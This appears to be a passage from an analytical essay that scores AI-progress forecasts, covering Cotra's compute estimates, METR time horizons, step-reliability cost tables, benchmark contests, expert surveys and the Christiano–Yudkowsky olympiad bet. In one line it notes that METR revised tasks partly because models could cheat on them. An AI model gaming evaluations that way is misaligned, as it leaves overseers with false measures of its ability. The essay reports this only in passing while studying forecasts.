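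Critics mostly attacked the comparison with biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that we can learn almost nothing about how much computation a machine would need from how much the brain uses, because the two use it so differently. But much of the forecast's error came from a less conspicuous input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement roughly every two to three years. OpenAI had measured a halving time of 16 months in image recognition, but she expected slower progress on abilities that researchers couldn't yet test and tune for directly. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models.

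Over six years, the requirement falls by a factor of about 5 if it halves every two and a half years, and by a factor of 512 if it halves every eight months.

Suppose that in 2020 the requirement was ten orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could afford, or about 33 doublings. Cotra assumed that, in the long run, computing power per dollar would double every two and a half years and spending would double every two years, which together close 0.9 doublings of the gap each year. Algorithmic progress at her assumed rate closes another 0.4 a year, so the gap closes in about 2045. At the measured rate, algorithmic progress closes 1.5 doublings a year instead, and the gap closes in 2034, eleven years earlier, with the assumptions about biology unchanged.

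Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022. Extrapolating a measure of overall performance would have avoided this mistake, because overall performance reflects algorithmic progress even if no one has measured that progress separately. In 2020, though, there was no time horizon to extrapolate, and she could not have used such a trend to predict what would happen if spending or chip production slowed. She could have treated the halving time as unknown. Halving times from eight months to three years give dates from 2034 to 2047 in the same calculation.

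## Moving from a measured trend to real-world results

A forecaster can extend a trend line correctly and still be wrong about its consequences. The line predicts a measurement, such as a time horizon of 100 hours, but people making plans want to know which jobs AI will do, how well, and how much that will save. Answering those questions takes a second forecast, which often fails because usefulness doesn't rise in proportion to the measurement.

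### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a job has ten steps, the AI must get every one right, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the others. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. At 99% per step, the job succeeds about 90% of the time.

Now suppose that the job costs $1,000 when a person does it, and that checking the AI's attempt costs $200. The firm lets the AI try first and pays a person to redo the job whenever the attempt fails:

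| Success per step | Whole job succeeds | Average cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | $1,090 |
| 90% | 35% | $850 |
| 95% | 60% | $600 |
| 99% | 90% | $300 |
| 99.9% | 99% | $210 |

Below about 85% reliability per step, the AI costs the firm money, so a sensible manager doesn't use it. Anyone who judged AI by its effect on this firm would see no effect for years and then a rapid increase, even if reliability rose smoothly throughout. The example is pessimistic because real agents can notice and fix some of their errors. An agent that makes a mistake in 10% of steps but fixes half of those mistakes is as good as one with 95% reliability.

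Headline time horizons are usually given at 50% success, which Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a low bar. He also complains that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR's curve, with its average slope of 0.6, gives a rough idea of the difference. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, a 95% horizon of 54 minutes and a 99% horizon of 8 minutes. The 99% figure is mostly a guess about the shape of the curve, but a firm that needs 99% reliability clearly should not plan around the 27 hours.

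For other work, a low success rate is enough. Lewis points out that any success at all would be transformative in work such as making scientific breakthroughs. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* and Retraction Watch, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. That rate would make a payroll system worthless, but it is useful in mathematics because mathematicians can discard the failures.

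But they have to find them first. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others the same day. The cost of checking therefore matters as much as the success rate. If checking cost the firm in the table $700 instead of $200, the firm would lose money by using AI that is 90% reliable per step.

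### Which height on the chart matters

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, to show why nobody knows which level on a trend line matters. Perplexity falls along a fairly straight line as developers train larger models, so someone can predict next year's value. But nobody could have worked out from that value how well the model would play chess, and developers had to run the model to find out. The companion argues that nobody can work out from the trend line the level at which AI could kill everyone, either.

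This is right about abilities that nobody has yet observed, because nobody can fit a conversion from the measure to an event that has never happened. But it is too pessimistic about the rest. Once models start to succeed at a task, people can compare that success with the measure and fit a conversion, as Ho and colleagues did between their capabilities index and the time horizon.

Even the time horizon, which has units that people understand, is a poor guide to particular jobs. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, asks why AI has not taken over most tasks that take people ten minutes or an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write them as part of daily life. The essay's main explanation is that METR's estimates come from three sets of tasks, mostly in software, and may not carry over to other work.

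Time horizons can also lead people to underestimate what AI agents can do. In February 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, and moved a huge game to another platform. Cotra says a person working alone would have needed weeks or months for each. The results had flaws but were much better than a naive reading of the time horizon would have predicted. These jobs were unusually well specified. An agent writing a compiler, for example, can check whether it compiles a test program and keep trying until it does. Agents with a 12-hour horizon could therefore do months of human work on one kind of task and still fail at a ten-minute task of another kind.

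### Tasks that AI cannot do at all

A forecaster has nothing to extrapolate when every model so far has scored zero. Erdil therefore recommends extrapolation for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, and reasoning from first principles for tasks it can't do at all or does very badly. He thinks most future economic gains will come from the second group, so forecasters who only extrapolate will badly underestimate those gains.

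His evidence is a series of forecasts, each based on the assumption that all later AI would resemble the AI of the time. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in an influential economics paper that computers could do a task only if a programmer could specify the rules for it, at a time when neural networks were making that untrue. Later in the decade, others described AI as a cheap source of predictions, before it began to write and draw. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do omits programming, mathematics, reading comprehension, question answering and image generation.

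Erdil applies the same criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The calculation starts from estimates that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that 23% of those would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. If automation cuts the cost of that work by 15%, output per dollar on those tasks rises by about 17.6%, and total output rises by 0.8%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that AI will add nothing on tasks outside the 20% for a decade. If AI could affect 60% of tasks, and 80% of those were worth automating, the same formula would give an 8.4% rise in output.

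First principles don't give a precise answer either. Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that about 10²⁴ operations of training are enough if the learning algorithm is good. Developers already have that much computing power, so they lack only the algorithm. He assumes that finding it could take anywhere from about 10³⁰ operations, an upper estimate of what the world has used so far, to 10⁴⁵, with every factor of ten equally likely. If the world's total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make do with a worse algorithm by using more computing power.

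Spreading the probability evenly over fifteen factors of ten expresses ignorance, much as Laplace's rule does, and another spread would give a different answer. The method is better at showing that something is possible than at predicting when it will happen. Extrapolators eventually reached a similar conclusion. Twenty months later, the AI Futures Project was using measured trends to forecast AI that could automate research in 2027.

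### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated how abruptly AI would change the world. Christiano expected fast but fairly smooth progress. His best-known prediction is that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and companies will use the mediocre one because it makes money. People would then have a few strange years to notice what was happening.

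Yudkowsky expected AI to have a modest effect on the economy until late in its development, and then to cross some threshold. He often compares this to a nuclear reactor, where each added layer of uranium increases the reaction a little until one more layer makes it self-sustaining. Similarly, human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but only humans built cities.

They also disagreed about what history shows. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, surprised most people. Inside the company, its rating had probably climbed gradually, and researchers had already published most of the techniques it combined. But after an event, someone can nearly always find a measure that puts it on a straight line. This is a problem for the smooth view unless its supporters name the measure beforehand.

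The ten-step job helps to show where the two views part. A smooth rise in reliability makes any one job change abruptly, as Yudkowsky's reactor does. But jobs have different lengths:

| Steps in the job | 90% per step | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 37% | 90% |

Short jobs become practical first and long ones last, so the total across an economy rises much more smoothly than any row of the table. This supports Christiano's view where many independent jobs matter, but not if one job matters more than all the others combined, as automated AI research could.

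Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would resolve before the end of the world, because they expected similar things in the near term. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

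Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, which is a small shift for such a large question.

The bet also tested the speed of progress better than its smoothness. Google DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point in 2024, so anyone extrapolating from that result would have expected gold the next year. Progress was much faster than Christiano expected, but there was a mediocre version first.

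### Benchmarks and work inside the labs

In November 2026 Naam compared the benchmark trends with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the capabilities index implied time horizons for the companies' models that were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He concludes that the best-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He doesn't blame the people who made them, because they had no real-world data.

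OpenAI's figures come from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two bands of task length, in the first two rows below. The other rows come from fitting METR's curve through those results, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

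| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This supports a good part of Naam's case. The 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured for the best public models. The 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply for OpenAI, and it hardly grew in seven months.

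The 50% horizon, by contrast, doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest 3.6 months but faster than the old seven-month trend. The 80% horizon is less reliable because it lies far outside the 2-to-8-hour range of the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. Naam's claim that the gap is widening quickly depends on this estimate.

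### Whether the comparisons match like with like

Naam also gives a 133-fold gap for OpenAI, based on comparing its internal horizon with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September. But METR's longest measured horizon for a public model in November was about the same length at only 50% success, and 80% horizons are several times shorter than 50% ones. The 133-fold gap is therefore mostly a gap between two estimates of benchmark performance. The 33-fold figure, which compares results for the same models, implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% success, which agrees well with METR's measurements.

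An hour of human work may also mean different things in METR's and OpenAI's figures. METR's times come largely from skilled people who had never seen the task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on problems in METR's own software. If OpenAI's time bands describe its own researchers, a 2.2-hour task there might take a newcomer between 11 and 40 hours. METR's 27 hours falls within that range, so this difference alone could explain the whole gap at 50%.

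Real assignments are also messier than test questions. When METR enlarged its task set, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat. No one cleans up a researcher's requests like this, and some of them may be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the replies he received. Suppose nobody could do 10% of the tasks. An agent would then have to succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual slope, that makes the 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter but the 50% horizon only 1.3 times shorter. Comparisons at 80% therefore exaggerate the gap more than comparisons at 50%.

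A gap between measured and real-world performance still matters to an employer if it comes from vague instructions and missing background. But it doesn't show that METR measured the wrong thing, or that the next model will be no better.

The rule against human intervention is also strict. OpenAI's September instalment reports that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks from the previous six months. Counting successes with human help therefore more than doubles the total. For that instalment, another AI system judged whether each attempt had worked, and the analysis dropped uncertain cases, which could raise or lower the success rate. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures.

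The improvement over time is the least certain part, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate would rise without better models if researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, and it would understate progress if they began delegating more ambitious ones. OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks may have changed. The mix strongly affects the overall rate, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

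An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, though the question was hypothetical. That answer makes sense if a researcher can start several agents at once and quickly see which ones failed, as the firm that could check work easily was able to do. The unaided success rate is therefore also a poor measure of usefulness, and on this evidence it is too pessimistic.

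### Judgement

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, which may take a year to show results. Progress on benchmarks could therefore be faster than progress elsewhere for as long as this training method dominates.

METR added some tasks without clear answers in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how often METR would use a proposal from a human applicant. Forecasters also can't extrapolate from that zero, because a model whose ideas all fall just below the standard scores the same as one whose ideas are nonsense, even though the next version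 of the first model might produce useful ones.

In interviews, OpenAI researchers made similar complaints about agents' poor judgement and "AI slop." High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents wrote at the company in the summer. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Because these are anecdotes from a company that sells the agents, they show that agents now contribute something, but very little about how much.

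### The Remote Labor Index

Erdil wrote in March 2025 that there was no good benchmark for remote work. If there were one, he expected AI to do so badly that a straight line through the scores might put a perfect score decades or even centuries away. The *Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues that October, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

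Someone who assumed that AI had gained those 2.5 points in one year and would keep improving at that rate would have forecast 5% for late 2026 and 100% for about 2064. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

The results on these projects are the strongest evidence that AI progress isn't confined to tidy test questions. Each project is a whole job, judged on whether the work is good enough to deliver. The odds of success rose 27-fold in about a year, compared with a rate of about sixfold a year on OpenAI's 2-to-4-hour tasks.

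A further 27-fold rise would take the score to 95% by the end of 2027, but two record scores are a weak basis for that forecast. The same announcement gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so half of the record score depends on a single model. Developers had also known about the benchmark for a year and had a strong incentive to train for projects like these, which may have raised scores faster than the general ability to do freelance work. The remaining projects may also be harder.

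A client could try the AI first, spend a tenth of the project's price on checking the result, and hire a professional if it isn't good enough. With the best agent of October 2025, this would have cost 7.5% more than going straight to the professional. At a success rate of 21% it costs 11% less, and at 41.3% it costs 31% less. These figures exclude the price of the AI.

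## Scoring extrapolations against what happened

The outcomes of many AI forecasts are now known, so we can measure their errors. A fair score requires a checkable forecast fixed in advance and a baseline, such as repeating the latest value. A forecast that misses by one doubling is poor if the baseline would have missed by half a doubling, and good if the baseline would have missed by three.

### Errors in doublings and skill scores

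For a quantity that grows by a constant factor, the natural measure of error is log₂(outcome / forecast), the number of doublings between the two. For test scores, which can't exceed 100%, the same formula works on the odds of a right answer. If the forecast is 50% (odds of 1) and the outcome is 80% (odds of 4), the forecast is two doublings too low.

A skill score compares a forecaster's errors with those of a baseline:

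skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

METR's first trend line is a good example because Kwa and colleagues published it in March 2025, before the outcome was known. The best model they had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Sonnet, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. *METR time horizons* notes that the original report also said horizons might be doubling faster, every three to five months, based on only six data points.

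| Method | Forecast | Error in doublings | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 59 minutes | 2.29 too low | 0 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 143 minutes | 1.01 too low | 0.81 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 279 minutes | 0.05 too low | above 0.99 |

Almost any forecast of growth beats persistence when a quantity grows fivefold in nine months, so a skill of 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds. Forecasters with a more elaborate method should therefore also report its skill against a simple trend. Luck also contributed a lot to the near-perfect result for the four-month rate. A three-month rate would have predicted 469 minutes and a five-month rate 204, and METR's uncertainty about Opus 4.5 spans a wider range than that. This one outcome is enough to rule out persistence, but ranking growth rates would require many outcomes.

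Extrapolation can also do much worse than persistence. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 85-fold a year over the previous five and a half months. Revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, and on that trend it would have reached the size of the world economy in early 2028. The same trend gives about $207 billion a year by September, but the actual figure was around $65 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). After only four months, the trend was 1.7 doublings too high and persistence was 0.5 too low, giving a skill score of about −12. Wiblin offered the calculation to show how extreme the growth was and warned that the period was very short.

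### Hindcasts from other technologies

AI has too short a record to show how extrapolation errors grow over decades, but other technologies have longer ones. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. It treated each year in turn as the present, fitted six formulas to the earlier data, and compared the predictions with the later costs.

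The best formula was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. This is convenient for forecasters because Moore's law requires only a date, not a forecast of production.

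Errors grew more than proportionally with how far ahead the forecast was. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly with that distance, typically by 2.5% a year. If the error started from zero, forecasting twice as far ahead would make it four times as large.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, explained how errors of this kind build up. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. Let K be the typical size of a shock. After τ years the shocks have added up to a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes, which gives a variance of K²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

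variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term dominates at short distances and the second at long ones. Suppose that a measure of AI ability behaves this way, with shocks of half a doubling a year:

| Years ahead | Typical error, drift estimated from 5 changes | Typical error, drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 doublings | 0.5 doublings |
| 5 | 1.6 doublings | 1.1 doublings |
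| 10 | 2.7 doublings | 1.6 doublings |
| 20 | 5.0 doublings | 2.2 doublings |

The forecaster with five changes to learn from is typically off by a factor of nearly seven after ten years and 32 after twenty. Most of the twenty-year error comes from a slightly wrong estimate of the growth rate.

When Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, they had to allow for correlation between consecutive shocks to get the size of the forecast errors right. Once they had done that and divided each technology's errors by its own typical shock, the errors from very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore use a series' past volatility to decide how wide a forecast range should be, which most AI forecasts don't do.

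These hindcasts probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is in practice. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a statistically clear record of improvement, and nobody compiles decades of cost data for a failed product. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which technologies would end up in the database.

### Steinhardt's contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to run a contest to forecast results on several AI benchmarks. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting* (2022). The benchmarks included MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

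The best score on MATH had been 6.9%, and the forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025. They expected the odds of a correct answer to double about once, but the odds doubled 3.8 times, so the forecast was 2.8 doublings too low. Its skill against persistence was 0.45. On MMLU, they forecast 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%, a much smaller error of 0.6 doublings.

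Steinhardt at first thought the MATH forecasts were too aggressive. On another benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures, progress was slower than the contest's forecasters predicted, so they were not too cautious on every benchmark.

The size of the MATH error also depends on the date the forecast was scored. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, in the last days of June 2022. If Google had waited until July, the error would have been far smaller. Scoring a forecast on several dates protects against such accidents of timing.

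MATH had come out only months before the contest, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend and had to rely on judgement about how hard the problems were. Trend extrapolation therefore shouldn't be blamed for the miss.

### What AI researchers expected

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 researchers gave median dates of 2024 for AI translating languages better than people and 2026 for it writing high-school essays. Language models could do both respectably by 2023. These errors are small, although what counts as success at either task is debatable.

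The same researchers were much less consistent about broad questions. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within about 45 years, but thought it would take about 120 years to reach an even chance that machines could fully automate every job, which is nearly the same event. In a later pair of surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Answers that shift this much with the wording or the year are poor extrapolations, and may not be extrapolations at all.

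Mathematics produced the largest error. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the result holds up, it came less than two years after the survey, rather than the roughly thirty years the researchers expected.

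Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy." Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. There was no series of past successes at having new ideas to extrapolate from, so he was forecasting how one ability relates to another.

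### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to make forecasts. About half were superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests, and most of the others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks. They worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. The institute later scored their forecasts on the questions that had come due by 2025.

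Four of those questions concerned AI: MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. For the olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035, ten years too late, and the specialists' was 2030, five years too late.

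This is a bad result for a group picked for accuracy, probably because superforecasters lean on base rates. Questions about whether something dramatic will happen by a given date usually resolve as no, so a forecaster who starts from that record will do well on most questions. But the relevant base rate for a benchmark is how fast benchmark scores rise. By late 2022, scores on MATH had already risen from 6.9% to 50% in about a year.

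The participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as making hydrogen cheaply from clean electricity, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Those who were most accurate on near-term questions did not have clearly different views from the others about the long-term risk of catastrophe. Accuracy over three years is therefore little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

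### Todd's review of 18 months

The forecasts in Todd's review from October 2026 are more recent, and many come from people who knew about the faster trend. Todd took part in a panel called LEAP, for which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. In August 2025 he forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Every forecast in this table was for the end of 2026:

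| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | at least 5.1 doublings too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | at least 1.9 doublings too low |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 | eight months late |
| METR's 80% time horizon (Todd) | 6 hours | on track | small |
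| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | at least 0.15 doublings too low |

The errors on the two benchmarks are measured in doublings of the odds. Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster had larger errors.

He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Averaging is sensible when the two trends are equally likely, but it guarantees a moderate error whichever one holds.

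His second mistake was to think in percentage points. He now says that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and that he had been treating it more like going from 10% to 12%. The odds roughly double in both cases, with 1.0 doublings from 2% to 4% and 1.2 from 10% to 20%. Comparing scores by their ratio fails at higher scores, since 60% can't double. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts had improved.

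Not all of his forecasts were too low. He expected the leading companies to have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He and most of the panel also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. There has been none, so the persistence forecast was correct on those questions.

His review found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to eighteen months.

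### AI 2027 on its own scorecard

The AI 2027 scenario starts from the assumption that progress will accelerate, so it can be checked for the opposite mistake, predicting too much progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. Its main estimate is that progress on the quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of real time brought the progress predicted for about eight months. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the figure to 75%, and Todd quotes a range of 70 to 90%.

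The authors graded their own predictions and had to decide how to combine very different ones. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a more flattering 75% from the start, but they chose the lower figure because they thought it was the better indicator.

Their worst benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%. In terms of odds, their forecast was 1.0 doublings too high, while a persistence forecast, which assumes the score stays at 72%, would have been 0.2 doublings too low. A separate public survey's forecast for the end of 2025 was also too high, but by less, at 88% against an outcome of 81%.

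Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected OpenAI to reach an annual rate of $18 billion in 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. Survey respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of two. By September 2026 even AI 2027's forecast was too low, at $38 billion for the largest company when Anthropic had reached about $65 billion. The same forecasters therefore overestimated progress on a coding benchmark while underestimating revenue in the same year, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to exaggerate.

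### Cotra's 24 hours

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, she was guessing over 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours.

The January forecast and the 27-hour figure may well be on different scales. The forecast was for METR's older tasks, on which readings above 16 hours are unreliable, and the 27 hours comes from a new set. Taken at face value, the numbers make the January forecast almost exactly right and the March correction a large mistake. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. It also repeats a description of recent models as able to finish tasks of "about a work week," which would be closer to 40 hours than 27.

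The most direct way to compare the scales is to measure the same models on both. If a model had a horizon of 12 hours on the old tasks and 8 on the new ones, a ratio of 1.5, then 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to about 40 on the old, the top of Cotra's range. A ratio that large is quite possible, since METR's previous change of tasks, in January 2026, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

METR's growth rate allows a cruder check. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes when it came out in November 2025. If horizons on the old scale doubled every 3.6 months after that, they would have reached about 52 hours a year later. This assumes that the rate is the same on both scales, which is more likely than that the levels are. The errors for the two possible outcomes, in doublings, are:

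| Forecast for the end of 2026 | If the outcome is 27 hours | If it is 52 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, 5 hours | 2.4 too low | 3.4 too low |
| Two doublings a year, 20 hours | 0.4 too low | 1.4 too low |
| Cotra in January, 24 hours | 0.2 too low | 1.1 too low |
| Cotra in March, 100 hours | 1.9 too high | 0.9 too high |

The January forecast beats both baselines in both columns. Its skill against persistence is 0.99 in the first column and 0.89 in the second. Its skill against the simple trend of two doublings a year is 0.85 and 0.35, so the small upward adjustment for a possible speed-up improved the forecast. Whether the outcome falls within the range of 15 to 40 hours depends on the conversion between the scales.

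The March guess is too high in both columns, though a new model could still change that before the year ends. Cotra had good reasons for revising. METR's older set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. But when a model can solve most of the tasks in a set, its results are little help in estimating how far its ability extends beyond them. Cotra was also guessing what a suitable measurement would show if someone could make one, and doubted that METR would be able to.

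She raised a deeper problem with scoring any forecast of horizons this long. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project of several months can usually be split into smaller pieces. If long projects were completely divisible, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work through projects of any size, and a horizon of 1,000 hours would mean little more than one of 100. She thinks they probably aren't, since splitting up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

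A forecast about "the best model" needs a rule for which models count, because METR tests only some models, often weeks after their release. When it last updated the page for the older tasks in May, it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A forecast of the record can therefore be scored as too high because METR hasn't tested a model that would have reached it.

### Sceptics who expected a stall

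Forecasts of a slowdown are harder to score because they rarely come with numbers. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, attacked people who used METR's trend to argue that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2030. The author later added "It looks like I was wrong!" at the top of the post.

It is unclear from the note which of the post's several claims was wrong, and some have held up well. METR's trend line was based on few data points. Extrapolating it put month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, and the author reasonably argued that important new ideas take at least a month, so the trend alone pointed to the 2030s. The author also observed that ordinary models had levelled off at tasks of a few minutes while reasoning models kept improving. Epoch AI later used the same division to describe the acceleration, though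 the author took it as a reason for doubt.

The failed forecast was in the replies below the post, where the author wrote that progress seemed to have been slowing for a couple of years and would stall if this continued. This was also an extrapolation, but it was based on the author's own experience of using the models, which the author didn't find increasingly useful. METR's measurements had shown the opposite. When a commenter asked what would change the author's mind, the answer included new discoveries by AI and METR's results holding up, both of which happened. Naming this evidence beforehand made the concession possible, and few sceptics or enthusiasts do it.

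Another commenter pointed out that the post inconsistently dismissed METR's line for having too few points but offered interest rates as a reasonable alternative, on the theory that rates would be high if investors expected such AI soon. The author replied that neither was reliable.

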